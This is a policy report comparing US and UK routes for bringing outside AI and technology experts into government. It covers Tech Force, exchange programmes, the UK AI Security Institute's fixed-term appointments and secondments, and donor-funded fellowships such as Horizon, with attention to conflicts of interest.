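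CAISI might not need Tech Force to hire someone on leave. The Justice Department wrote that its reasoning could apply to other employees in similar positions, and OPM intends to use that reasoning for more schemes. NASA already has its own version of Tech Force, called NASA Force, and the Pentagon has a "War Force" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). A testing centre like CAISI would find the arrangement harder to use than a department with old software to replace, because a manager on leave from OpenAI would have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models, and CAISI has few developers to test.

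### The older exchange programmes

In 2002, long before Tech Force, Congress created the Information Technology Exchange Program, which had different terms and let agencies and companies lend each other technical staff. The law is still printed in the United States Code's *Information Technology Exchange Program* (2018), but agencies can no longer use it for new exchanges. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees* explains that no assignment could start more than five years after the law took effect.

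The Defense Department has two exchange programs of its own. The Cyber and Information Technology Exchange Program dates from 2009 and takes people who work on computer networks and security. It was active in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. The Public-Private Talent Exchange dates from 2016 and is open to a wider range of occupations. *Trading Places*, a 2021 study by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes better government, listed it as active.

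| Programme | Length | Who pays the company employee | Company staff who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force, managers on leave | 1 to 2 years | Agency | Nominees of partner companies |
| Information Technology Exchange Program (lapsed) | 3 months to 1 year, renewable for 1 year | Company | "Exceptional performers" in IT management |
| Defense cyber and IT exchange | 3 months to 1 year, renewable for 1 year | Company | "Exceptional" cyber or IT staff |
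| Defense Public-Private Talent Exchange | 3 months to 2 years, renewable for 2 years | Company | Mid-career staff with a secret-level clearance who earn no more than $172,500 |

The older exchanges and Tech Force differ mainly in who employs and pays the person. A company employee on one of the older exchanges comes on detail and stays on the company payroll, as in a British secondment. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Information Technology Exchange Program (CITEP)* makes the home organisation responsible for all salary and allowances. Tech Force makes the person a federal employee on a federal salary, which costs the agency more but gives the company less influence over them. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, warned that people on the older kind of exchange might have "divided loyalties" because their company kept paying them. The same concern applies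 to Tech Force managers' shares, though not to their salaries.

The older programmes also let civil servants go to companies. Afterwards they must work for the government for as long as they were away, or twice as long under the Public-Private Talent Exchange. Tech Force only brings people into government. Hennecken wants to add exchanges in the other direction, perhaps starting with NASA, whose staff have visited companies such as Boeing for only a week or two at a time. Even six months may be too short. A Navy employee who spent that long at a consulting firm told the Partnership that the firm expected its staff to network and find their own work, which she could not really do in that time.

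Neither Defense Department programme looks well suited to AI companies. The salary limit on the Public-Private Talent Exchange would exclude most experienced engineers at a frontier developer. Before an exchange begins, the Pentagon, the company and the participant must sign an agreement, and company staff must file a financial disclosure report and a disqualification statement (Department of Defense, 2021). The cyber exchange is limited to 50 Defense Department staff at a time.

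Agencies have made limited use of all these powers. The Partnership for Public Service interviewed programme managers and participants and concluded that the government had too little practical experience of exchanges to realise their benefits. Some managers said that finding companies was the hardest part, because firms feared they might lose contracts if they lent staff. OPM also had a version of Schedule A for industry exchanges, but the Partnership found no agency that had used it for one. It recommended opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, which would have given every agency a simpler route.

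Managers of these programmes told the Partnership that they had avoided conflicts of interest and could not recall a civil servant leaving because of an exchange. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they were describing their own programmes and had few cases to draw from.

### The dispute over replacing permanent staff

Kupor came to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2025 from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he was managing partner. Kupor (2026) argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that the government has set up a false choice between a public career and a private one. Federal employees make up less than 2 per cent of American workers, and he wants more of the rest to spend a year or two in government. He says few would come if they had to give up shares they had already earned.

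Kupor also points to the age of the federal workforce. He told Rogelberg (2026), in an interview in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that half of federal workers were within ten years of retirement age and only 7 per cent were in entry-level jobs. These figures are a good reason to hire young engineers, but they hardly justify borrowing managers. His argument for borrowing managers is that companies have people who are very good at running engineering teams.

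Critics say the government had many skilled technologists until it drove them out. It has lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since President Trump returned to office, according to OPM data. The administration closed 18F, an in-house software consultancy, and remade the US Digital Service, which had brought outside technologists into government for fixed terms, into the organization that housed DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told Axios that Tech Force seemed to overlap a great deal with the old Digital Service. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had with people who "may still be beholden to an outside employer".

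Tech Force is too small to replace the IT staff who left, since its 500 engineers amount to about 3 per cent of that loss. Only a few are known to have a company to return to. But the critics are right that the government dismantled teams that did similar work and is now paying to rebuild some of that capacity. OPM told agencies in its rules for the lapsed exchange programme (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) not to use details to get round staff ceilings or as a substitute for "more appropriate personnel decisions". Those rules do not govern Tech Force appointments, but they show that OPM once recognised the risk.

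The objection about ties to vendors is stronger, and it applies mainly to the managers. Many partner companies sell software or AI to the agencies where their employees might work. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he would have refused to let someone advise on AI while holding AI shares. Kupor accepts some risk but thinks the benefits often justify it. OPM has said that employees on leave will stay out of matters affecting their companies, and Kupor adds that the agency would not put them in a position to make purchasing decisions.

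Those limits deal with the most obvious abuse, but an engineer can favour a vendor without buying anything. If a manager from a cloud-computing company designs a department's records system around tools that work best with that company's services, the department may find it expensive to switch suppliers later. An agency that still employs permanent engineers could reduce this risk by having one of them review the design.

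Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told NOTUS that joining Tech Force was a fairly cheap way for companies to win favour with a transactional administration. In August, CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner.

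Some members of Congress want more of the temporary recruits to stay. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026), published in November, describes a House bill to speed their move into the permanent civil service. That could be a real alternative to joining a partner company for early-career engineers finishing a two-year term. It would tempt few managers on leave, because they would have to give up their old jobs and any unvested shares.

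## Secondments and fixed-term posts in the UK AI Security Institute

British departments can borrow people from private companies, which American agencies cannot do under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. AISI seems to make little use of this freedom. It directly employs nearly all the highly paid outsiders whose terms are public, on two-year appointments, and no AI company appears to have lent it anyone.

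### Open competition and its exceptions

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* explains how to apply this requirement. The Act lets the Commission waive it if the needs of the civil service justify doing so, or to support a government employment programme.

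The Civil Service Commission has defined ten such exceptions, listed on its *Exceptions* page (last updated August 2026). Four cover transfers of staff or whole organisations and exchanges with the Northern Ireland Civil Service. Others cover employment programmes, former civil servants and people with "highly specialist skills". Of the 403 requests the Commission received in 2023–24, 55 per cent were for secondments (Exception 3) and 38 per cent for temporary appointments (Exception 1), according to its *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024).

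Under Exception 1, the department hires the person itself for a limited time because the work is urgent or the job is short-term. The person need not have any rare skill. Under Exception 3, the person still works for their home organisation. The review's example of a secondment is an engineer who specialised in sandboxing, which means running untrusted software where it can do no harm. The department had nobody with that expertise and could not match industry salaries. AISI also has difficulty matching industry salaries, but it has mostly used Exception 1.

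The Commission regards everyone appointed by exception as a civil servant, bound by the Civil Service Code and its duties of integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. A secondee from a company therefore owes these duties to the government while keeping a contract with the company. At the end of the term, Exception 10 lets departments make some people permanent if they came in under Exceptions 1 or 2, but it does not mention secondees.

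Departments can approve most junior exceptions themselves, for up to two years. The Civil Service Commission must approve an exception in advance if the job is at pay band 2 of the senior civil service, typically director level, or if the salary reaches the minimum for that band. The salary threshold applies pro rata to part-time work. In its review, the Commission reminded departments that the threshold also applies to secondees "irrespective of who pays". AISI's parent department would therefore need the Commission's approval to take on an engineer whose salary reached the threshold, even if an AI company lent the engineer for free.

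Appointments by exception made up about 7 per cent of civil-service appointments in 2024–25 (4,498 of 60,544), according to the Civil Service Commission. These posts can be advertised publicly. An AI Safety Institute advert for technical staff described the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)", but anyone could apply. The advert also listed secondment as a possible contract type.

### The terms of a secondment

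The home organisation, the host department and the secondee usually need to negotiate terms before the work starts. Under Civil Service guidance, departments should begin early and involve their personnel and finance staff from the outset, with lawyers where necessary. The home organisation and the department then record the terms in a secondment agreement.

A secondee normally receives the home organisation's annual pay rise, but does not usually receive the host's staff benefits, such as reward vouchers. According to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), a host that reimburses the salary must also pay value added tax (VAT), because it is buying a service from the home organisation.

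VAT applies even if the company makes no profit on the secondment. HMRC's *VAT Supply and Consideration*, a manual for tax officials, treats a secondment as a supply of staff even when the employer charges only for wages, national insurance and similar costs. If an engineer cost an AI company £250,000 a year in salary and employment costs, and AISI reimbursed the full amount, VAT at the standard 20 per cent would bring the bill to £300,000 unless the government could reclaim the tax. If the company charged nothing, no VAT would be due, because there would be no supply for payment. The tax therefore makes it slightly more attractive to accept staff free of charge, the arrangement that leaves a testing body most indebted to the company.

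Civil Service Careers tells host managers to hold regular conversations with secondees and make sure they receive feedback on their progress. The home organisation remains responsible for discipline and the terms of the secondee's return. AISI can handle both pay and discipline itself for a fixed-term employee, and it doesn't need another employer's agreement to extend the appointment.

### The class approvals

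In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help with hiring. According to the Commission, the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government. An ordinary exception would have required the department to find each candidate, write a case for that person and wait for the Commission to decide.

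The Commission and AISI instead tried what they called class approvals. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to a type of appointment and the conditions for making it before the department has identified anyone. The department can then appoint people who fit without asking again. The Commission also grants bulk approvals for groups of people whose names it already knows.

AISI's first approval covered a small number of posts. Its conditions limited the kinds of role and specified how AISI had to assess candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report regularly on the people it appointed, and the Commission monitored whether AISI met the conditions. As the reporting improved, the Commission expanded the pilot and allowed DSIT more exceptions.

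According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. AISI would probably struggle to fit all this into a week regularly. The approvals remove a wait for the regulator, but AISI still has to schedule the interviews and complete any security vetting that the job requires.

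The Civil Service Commission calls the pilot successful and has extended the approach to other organisations. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, says the pilot succeeded "not by lowering standards" but by applying them flexibly. But the Commission designed the scheme, and it gives no figures for how much faster AISI hired or how many good candidates AISI would otherwise have lost. Better evidence of success is that the Commission chose to give AISI more freedom after seeing its reports.

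Exception 1 is for urgent or short-lived work, but AISI has used it for a head of testing and a head of alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend), jobs that a permanent testing institute will presumably always need to fill. In its 2024 review of junior appointments, the Civil Service Commission criticised departments that took the full two years without explaining why they could not hold an open competition sooner. AISI had a good reason in 2024, when it was new and growing quickly, but that reason becomes less convincing as the institute gets older, unless open competition would still mean losing the candidates it wants.

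### What the appointment lists show

Every six months the Civil Service Commission publishes the senior appointments that departments have made under class and bulk approvals. In October 2025 its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* listed 33 people. It nominally covers April to September, but six of the AISI entries date from late October.

| Body or programme | People | Exception used | Length |
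|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority, lawyers | 12 | Secondment | 5 to 8 months |
| Foreign Office, senior research fellows | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Department for Education, school improvement adviser | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| DSIT, Digital Secondments Programme | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

All 15 people at AISI came on temporary appointments, and all 18 people elsewhere came on secondment. The four Foreign Office fellows were professors, and such fellows advise its teams on science and research. The lawyers seconded to the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, came from private law firms. Those firms may well act for companies that the authority investigates, so in Britain a commercial interest in a regulator's work does not by itself rule out a secondment.

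The AISI group included research engineers, software engineers, a data scientist and the chief information security officer. The Commission's threshold can be met by either grade or salary, so a software engineer on the list may have a director's pay without a director's rank. AISI reaches such salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil-service pay. The lowest package in the AI Safety Institute advert was £85,000, with a base salary of £42,495 and an allowance of £42,505. AISI's pension contribution, now 28.97 per cent, applies only to the base salary. On that package it would be about £12,300, half what it would be on the full £85,000.

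These 15 people are a small share of an institute with over a hundred technical experts. The Commission's list excludes people below the pay threshold, people whose names are confidential, and people who never took up the post. Some AISI staff work on national security, so the confidentiality rule could affect the institute more than most offices.

The few older figures for junior staff are consistent with this. In August 2024, DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request said that the department took on "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires", many of them for AISI. It is unclear how many of the secondees went to AISI. A second *Response* (2024) listed the exceptions DSIT had made between 4 July and 19 August that year. Five were AISI technical staff below the senior grades, none marked as secondees. DSIT marked one other person, a policy manager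 for AI, as a secondee, but did not place them in AISI.

The Commission also publishes a monthly list of the senior exceptions it has approved individually. It approved 71 between October 2025 and January 2026, and 62 of them were secondments. The October list includes five DSIT Fellows on 12-month secondments, one of them an adviser on AI for science. DSIT ran the fellowship through its Expert Exchange Programme, which it called the "gold standard" for civil-service secondments, and by April 2026 it was advertising for a fourth group (DSIT, 2026). AISI's parent department regularly borrowed experts, so AISI's preference for direct employment looks like a choice.

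There is one probable exception. On 24 December 2025 the Commission approved a 24-month secondment to DSIT for Jacob Pfau, a research scientist, following a fair and open competition. The Commission's December list does not mention AISI, but *Jacob Pfau*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as a research scientist at AISI and a doctoral student at New York University. The secondment was therefore almost certainly to AISI. The university may have lent him, but doctoral students are not always employees, so his home organisation could be another body. The Commission also noted that the approval came within 12 months of an earlier exception, so he was probably not new to government.

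Neither the November nor the January list from the Civil Service Commission has an entry recognisably from AISI. This is weak evidence about the institute's hiring, because people covered by its class approvals appear only in the six-monthly lists. The Commission's next six-monthly list, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), covers October 2025 to March 2026.

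The monthly lists can also lag well behind events. Three of the 31 approvals in December and January were at least partly retrospective, including one for a Treasury secondee whose first 12 months had never been approved. A secondment to AISI could go unrecorded for a year if the department forgot to request approval.

### Academics who kept a university post

AISI's first research directors included two Oxford academics, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield. Gal was a tutorial fellow in computer science at Christ Church when he joined AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023, according to the college's announcement, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. AISI advertised for researchers to join a team under him and work on explaining and altering the behaviour of models, according to a copy of the advert on the job site Jobijoba. AISI now lists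 him as a former research director.

Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, followed in early 2024, and his college announced the move in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*. He held his Oxford and AISI posts at the same time. The University of Oxford's page *Christopher Summerfield* lists his AISI title alongside his professorship, his college fellowship and a research award from the Wellcome Trust, and describes the work of his Oxford group.

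It is unclear whether Oxford seconded either of them or AISI employed them part-time. The arrangement would determine who paid them and could discipline them. Oxford might have kept them on full salary and billed the government for some of their time, or reduced their hours while AISI paid them separately. AISI also uses consulting contracts, which its careers page mentions alongside secondments.

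Practice elsewhere in Whitehall makes it plausible that Gal and Summerfield joined AISI on secondment, but this is weak evidence because AISI has departed from Whitehall practice in its other hiring. Departments usually recruit their chief scientific advisers from universities. The three in the Commission's December list were all secondees, on terms of 12 to 36 months, even though each was chosen by open competition.

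### Whether AI companies have lent staff

The best-known people who came to AISI from AI companies left those companies to do so. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind and joined AISI as a research director in December 2023, but did not formally start until April 2024. A secondee would have stayed on DeepMind's payroll and had a job there to return to. Irving later became AISI's chief scientist. When he decided to return to California, he planned to start a nonprofit and continue advising AISI.

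The salary rule makes the absence of company secondees from the Commission's lists more significant. An experienced engineer at a frontier developer almost certainly earns more than the pay band 2 minimum, and that salary counts even if the company pays all of it. The Commission would therefore have to approve the secondment and, unless the name was confidential, publish it. Among the senior secondments in the October 2025 class list and the four monthly lists that followed, Pfau's is the only one with an apparent link to AISI.

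Those lists cover less than a year of AISI's three-year history, and the Commission does not publish home organisations. An AI company could have lent someone in 2024, or lent a junior person on a lower salary. AISI's careers page says that benefits may differ for people on secondment, which suggests that it has had secondees or expects to. Publishing each secondee's home organisation would take almost no effort and would show whether any came from AI companies.

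### Why AISI may prefer to employ people directly

AISI's reasons have to be inferred, but the most important is probably independence. A secondee from an AI developer would have to declare that interest and avoid working on their employer's models, the ones they know best. AISI would also have to decide whether to give them access to a rival developer's models.

Irving gives a less obvious reason in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind, he thought most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies because they had the best access to models. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on having worked in a lab. In his view, company safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because they favour work that is easiest to do inside a company, and partly because of cultural preferences and some groupthink. He changed his mind after he left. Someone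 on a six-month secondment before returning to the company would have less time and less reason to do so. This is one person's experience, and Irving was about to found an independent research organisation when he described it, but it suggests that a company's influence on its staff goes beyond their financial interests.

Direct employment is also cheaper if AISI would otherwise reimburse the company. The engineer in the earlier example would cost £300,000 a year with VAT. The top salary in the AISI advert was £115,000, and a pension contribution at the current rate would add about £16,000. Even with employer's national insurance, AISI could hire two people for the cost of one secondee. This holds only if someone equally good will accept the lower salary, as some people do, though many do not.

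Class approvals give AISI another reason to prefer fixed-term appointments to secondments. AISI can appoint a candidate who meets the agreed conditions as soon as it has finished its own checks, whereas a secondment needs another employer's consent and a negotiation over money. The Commission approved Pfau's secondment individually, which suggests that AISI's class approvals may not cover secondments. If so, the quickest route into AISI requires people to give up their company jobs.

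Some people will not resign from an AI company to join AISI, especially if they would forfeit several years of unvested shares. A leave of absence on the Tech Force model would let them keep the shares, but they would then have a financial stake in a company that AISI tests. AISI's approach favours people who can afford to leave or have already decided to, and it may miss some people with the most recent knowledge.

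The Civil Service Commission says it will extend an exception beyond the two-year limit only in rare cases and for a strong business reason, but 20 of the 71 approvals between October 2025 and January 2026 involved an extension. AISI will soon need to decide whom to keep, because the first of the 24-month terms in the October 2025 list should run out around the spring of 2027. People who want to stay could seek an extension or compete for a permanent post. For the rest, an AI company is an obvious next employer, subject to the Business Appointment Rules on jobs after government. Even if AISI has no company employees on its staff, some of its staff will be hoping for a job at an AI company.

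## Fellowships that place outside-funded experts in government

In a placement fellowship, a donor funds someone to work in a government office, and the office directs the work. A nonprofit usually selects and trains the fellows, helps them find an office and pays them. Most fellows have no previous employer to return to, so this route suits people who want to change careers, including those who have just left an AI company.

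AISI itself pays nearly all its senior recruits, but offices in Washington have relied on donors for some of their AI expertise. This has led to two public disputes, one about money from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the other about the foundation Open Philanthropy. In both, critics said donors were buying influence over AI policy.

### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, recruits experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for one or two years. According to the call for its 2027 fellowship, which Rutgers posted for its students, applicants do not need policy experience, but fellows must have the right to work in the United States and live near Washington.

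Horizon fellows start with ten weeks of part-time remote training. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said they learn who the main players in policy are and how to write for them, and hear from guest speakers who have worked in the field.

Matching comes next, in April and May for the 2027 group. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers, and nearly all find a placement. Horizon starts paying them when the placement begins, and the host then directs all their work. A fellow at a federal agency may be there on an IPA assignment from a nonprofit.

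Opportunity Desk lists Horizon's 2027 salaries as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for the middle tier and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Each fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A middle-tier fellow therefore costs Horizon $150,000 a year, or $300,000 for a two-year placement, before any help with moving to Washington. An office with a small budget would find it hard to turn down a fellow it doesn't have to pay.

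In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior tier now risks doing that, because its pay starts well above the top base salary on the main federal scale.

### TechCongress, AAAS and the British schemes

TechCongress, founded by former congressional aide Travis Moore, places technologists only in Congress. Its *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* explains that fellows choose an office with TechCongress' help and report to a senior staff member there, such as the chief of staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, runs an older and broader programme for scientists and engineers of all kinds. Caltech's *Public Policy & Public Service Fellowships* describes it as a year in a congressional office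 or a federal agency.

| Programme | Length | Hosts | Fellows' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 to 2 years | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | AI, biotechnology and other emerging technology |
| TechCongress, early-career | 10 months | Congress | Technology |
| TechCongress, senior | 12 months | Congress | Technology |
| AAAS | 1 year | Federal agencies, Congress | Science and engineering |

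These programmes are small. TechCongress placed 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026, but its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 in the 2026 group. Horizon had placed 15 fellows in Congress by late 2025, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats, in addition to those in agencies and think tanks. TechCongress pays less than Horizon. Its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists 2026 pay of $6,125 a month for early-career fellows, or $61,250 for the ten months, and about $96,700 for the year for senior fellows.

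Horizon gets most of its money from a few large donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million, or 39 per cent of the total. Another $6.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for many wealthy individuals, so the filings do not reveal the original donors.

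Horizon also funds similar programmes. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, the nonprofit at the centre of the Schmidt dispute. These grants don't give Horizon control over whom the others choose, and TechCongress has other backers, including the Knight Foundation. But an office that takes one fellow from each programme has less varied funding than it might think.

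The programmes protect fellows from donors' influence in different ways. Horizon has a written policy of refusing money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. TechCongress relies more on its selection process. Its call for 2023 fellows, reposted as After School Africa's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, said that an independent board would choose them. This is probably the better protection, because it can work even if a donor's motives are unclear.

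Britain's nearest equivalents differ mainly in who pays. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, runs policy fellowships that send academics into government departments, so no private donor is involved. Meta funds a fellowship through the Alan Turing Institute that places engineers in government for a year to build tools from openly available AI models. Meta has released such models itself, so it has a more direct commercial interest than a foundation does, even if the engineers are free to use a competitor's model.

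### Eric Schmidt's money and the White House science office

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had indirectly paid staff in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Winters (2022) summarised the report in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The best-documented case was that of Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden who became the office's chief of staff. The office's lawyers had also urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

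Critics objected because Schmidt had money in the industry whose rules the office helped to shape. His investments included Rebellion Defense, which was developing AI to sell to the military, and the AI company Abacus.AI. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President to spend much more on AI.

Schmidt Futures could not lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because it was a limited liability company, but the Federation of American Scientists could. The federation's Day One Project had set up a "Talent Hub" in 2021 to place fellows in agencies. *Working the Refs*, a critical account by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identifies this as the likely channel for the money.

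Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party distributed the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It pointed out that the science office had used pooled philanthropic money to help staff agencies for more than 25 years. It said that Politico had given no example of a policy decision by its staff.

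Politico reported in a follow-up that December that Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the administration. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, says the White House denied any undue influence and pointed to its ethics rules. It also cites a Schmidt Futures spokesperson's estimate that the company supplied no more than 30 per cent of the Day One Project's funds. A company could supply that much and still be one contributor among 20, but an equal share would have been 5 per cent, so the earlier statement may have made Schmidt's part sound smaller than it was.

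On 10 January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began a review of how agencies used the Act. He asked the science office to provide, within two weeks, a list of its assignees, their agreements, and all records that mentioned Schmidt or the Federation (Grassley, 2023). He wrote to ten agencies in all, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, an update from COSSA, an association that represents social scientists.

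His letter quotes an internal email from August 2021 in which Elaine Ho, the science office's deputy chief of staff for workforce, wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source for Marc". Aidinoff was to join as a Day One fellow. He served for six weeks on those terms before he became acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended.

The email weakens the claim that a neutral party distributed pooled money according to need, because officials had linked one donor to one named person. It does not contradict Schmidt Futures' claim that it had no control over appointments. On this evidence, the government wanted a former Biden adviser and found someone to pay for him. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* went further than the emails in Grassley's letter support. The emails show that officials relied on Schmidt's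 money, which could have made them reluctant to displease him, but they don't show that he got anything in return.

Grassley's review seems to have ended without public findings. COSSA doubted at the time that the review would get far while Democrats held the Senate. Republicans took control in 2025, but the rules on assignments have stayed the same. Anyone repeating the review today would still have to ask each agency.

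### Horizon fellows and Open Philanthropy

The 2023 dispute concerned Open Philanthropy, which distributes money for Moskovitz and Tuna and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In October 2023 Politico reported that the organization was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the main findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows were working at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

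Some critics thought these fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from harms that AI was already causing. Others saw the fellows as a way for the industry to write its own rules. Open Philanthropy did have ties to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The AI researcher Deborah Raji connected the two worries. According to The New American, a partisan right-wing magazine, she argued that licensing would protect a few rich companies in Open Philanthropy's network from smaller competitors.

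Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off" from the start. He added that people who had worked at large AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them because of what they had seen there. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

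The fellowship's early history makes that separation look weaker than Levine suggested. Open Philanthropy set up the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot had no legal organisation of his own at first, and Levine said the people who ran the fellowship began as consultants to the foundation. Before the first placements, the organisers told prospective applicants that they especially wanted fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, above all AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy may have left the choice of individual fellows to the organisers, but its priorities were part of the original selection criteria.

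Horizon has been independent since then and says it does not screen applicants for ideology. It publishes a list of past fellows and their placements, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert hardly fits the programme now.

The dispute resumed in 2025 over export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that many people in effective altruism, a movement to which Moskovitz has ties, favour such controls. One Horizon fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

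The Examiner's most prominent example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. He hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The article does not show that the fellow changed Banks's position, and he could have chosen the fellow because they already agreed.

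Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Export controls fit that charge poorly, because they reduce chip companies' sales and OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the need for them. The fellows also disagree among themselves, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI and against heavy regulation. It is more plausible that a donor's outlook is spreading through Congress than that companies are inserting their staff there, though a few published essays are not enough to tell how common that outlook is among fellows.

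### What a donor can influence without giving orders

Horizon defends itself mainly by pointing out that hosts direct the fellows. This is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, and neither dispute produced evidence that any donor did. But donors can still affect which people an office has to choose from, even if they never speak to a fellow.

Suppose that 30 per cent of qualified technologists think catastrophic risk should be the government's main concern about AI, but 70 per cent of a programme's fellows think so. An office that judges these fellows purely on ability will hire someone with that view about seven times in ten, compared with about three times in ten through an open search. The office could correct for this by asking candidates what they think, but an office usually wants a fellow because it knows little about AI, so it may not realise which opinions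 are unusual.

Selecting fellows is therefore a form of influence, though the host office limits it. A senator who dislikes export controls is unlikely to pick a fellow who campaigns for them, and can ignore any such advice. Fellows probably have the most effect on questions where the office has no settled view, as was the case for many offices on AI in 2023. Where the office and the fellow already agree, the fellow mainly gives the office more capacity to act. Banks might have written the same bill without a fellow, but perhaps later or less well.

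Donors also influence which subjects get attention. A congressional committee that can have an AI specialist for free, but has to pay for a housing specialist, will probably do more work on AI, whatever the fellow believes. Many people would welcome more work on AI, since Congress knew little about it and needed to learn, but it still means that private donors are influencing how public offices spend their time.

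A fellow who hopes to work next at a think tank funded by the fellowship's donor also has a reason to stay on good terms with that donor. Open Philanthropy, for example, was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank where Zwetsloot worked before Horizon. Disclosure forms record a secondee's tie to an employer, but not a fellow's hope of a future job.

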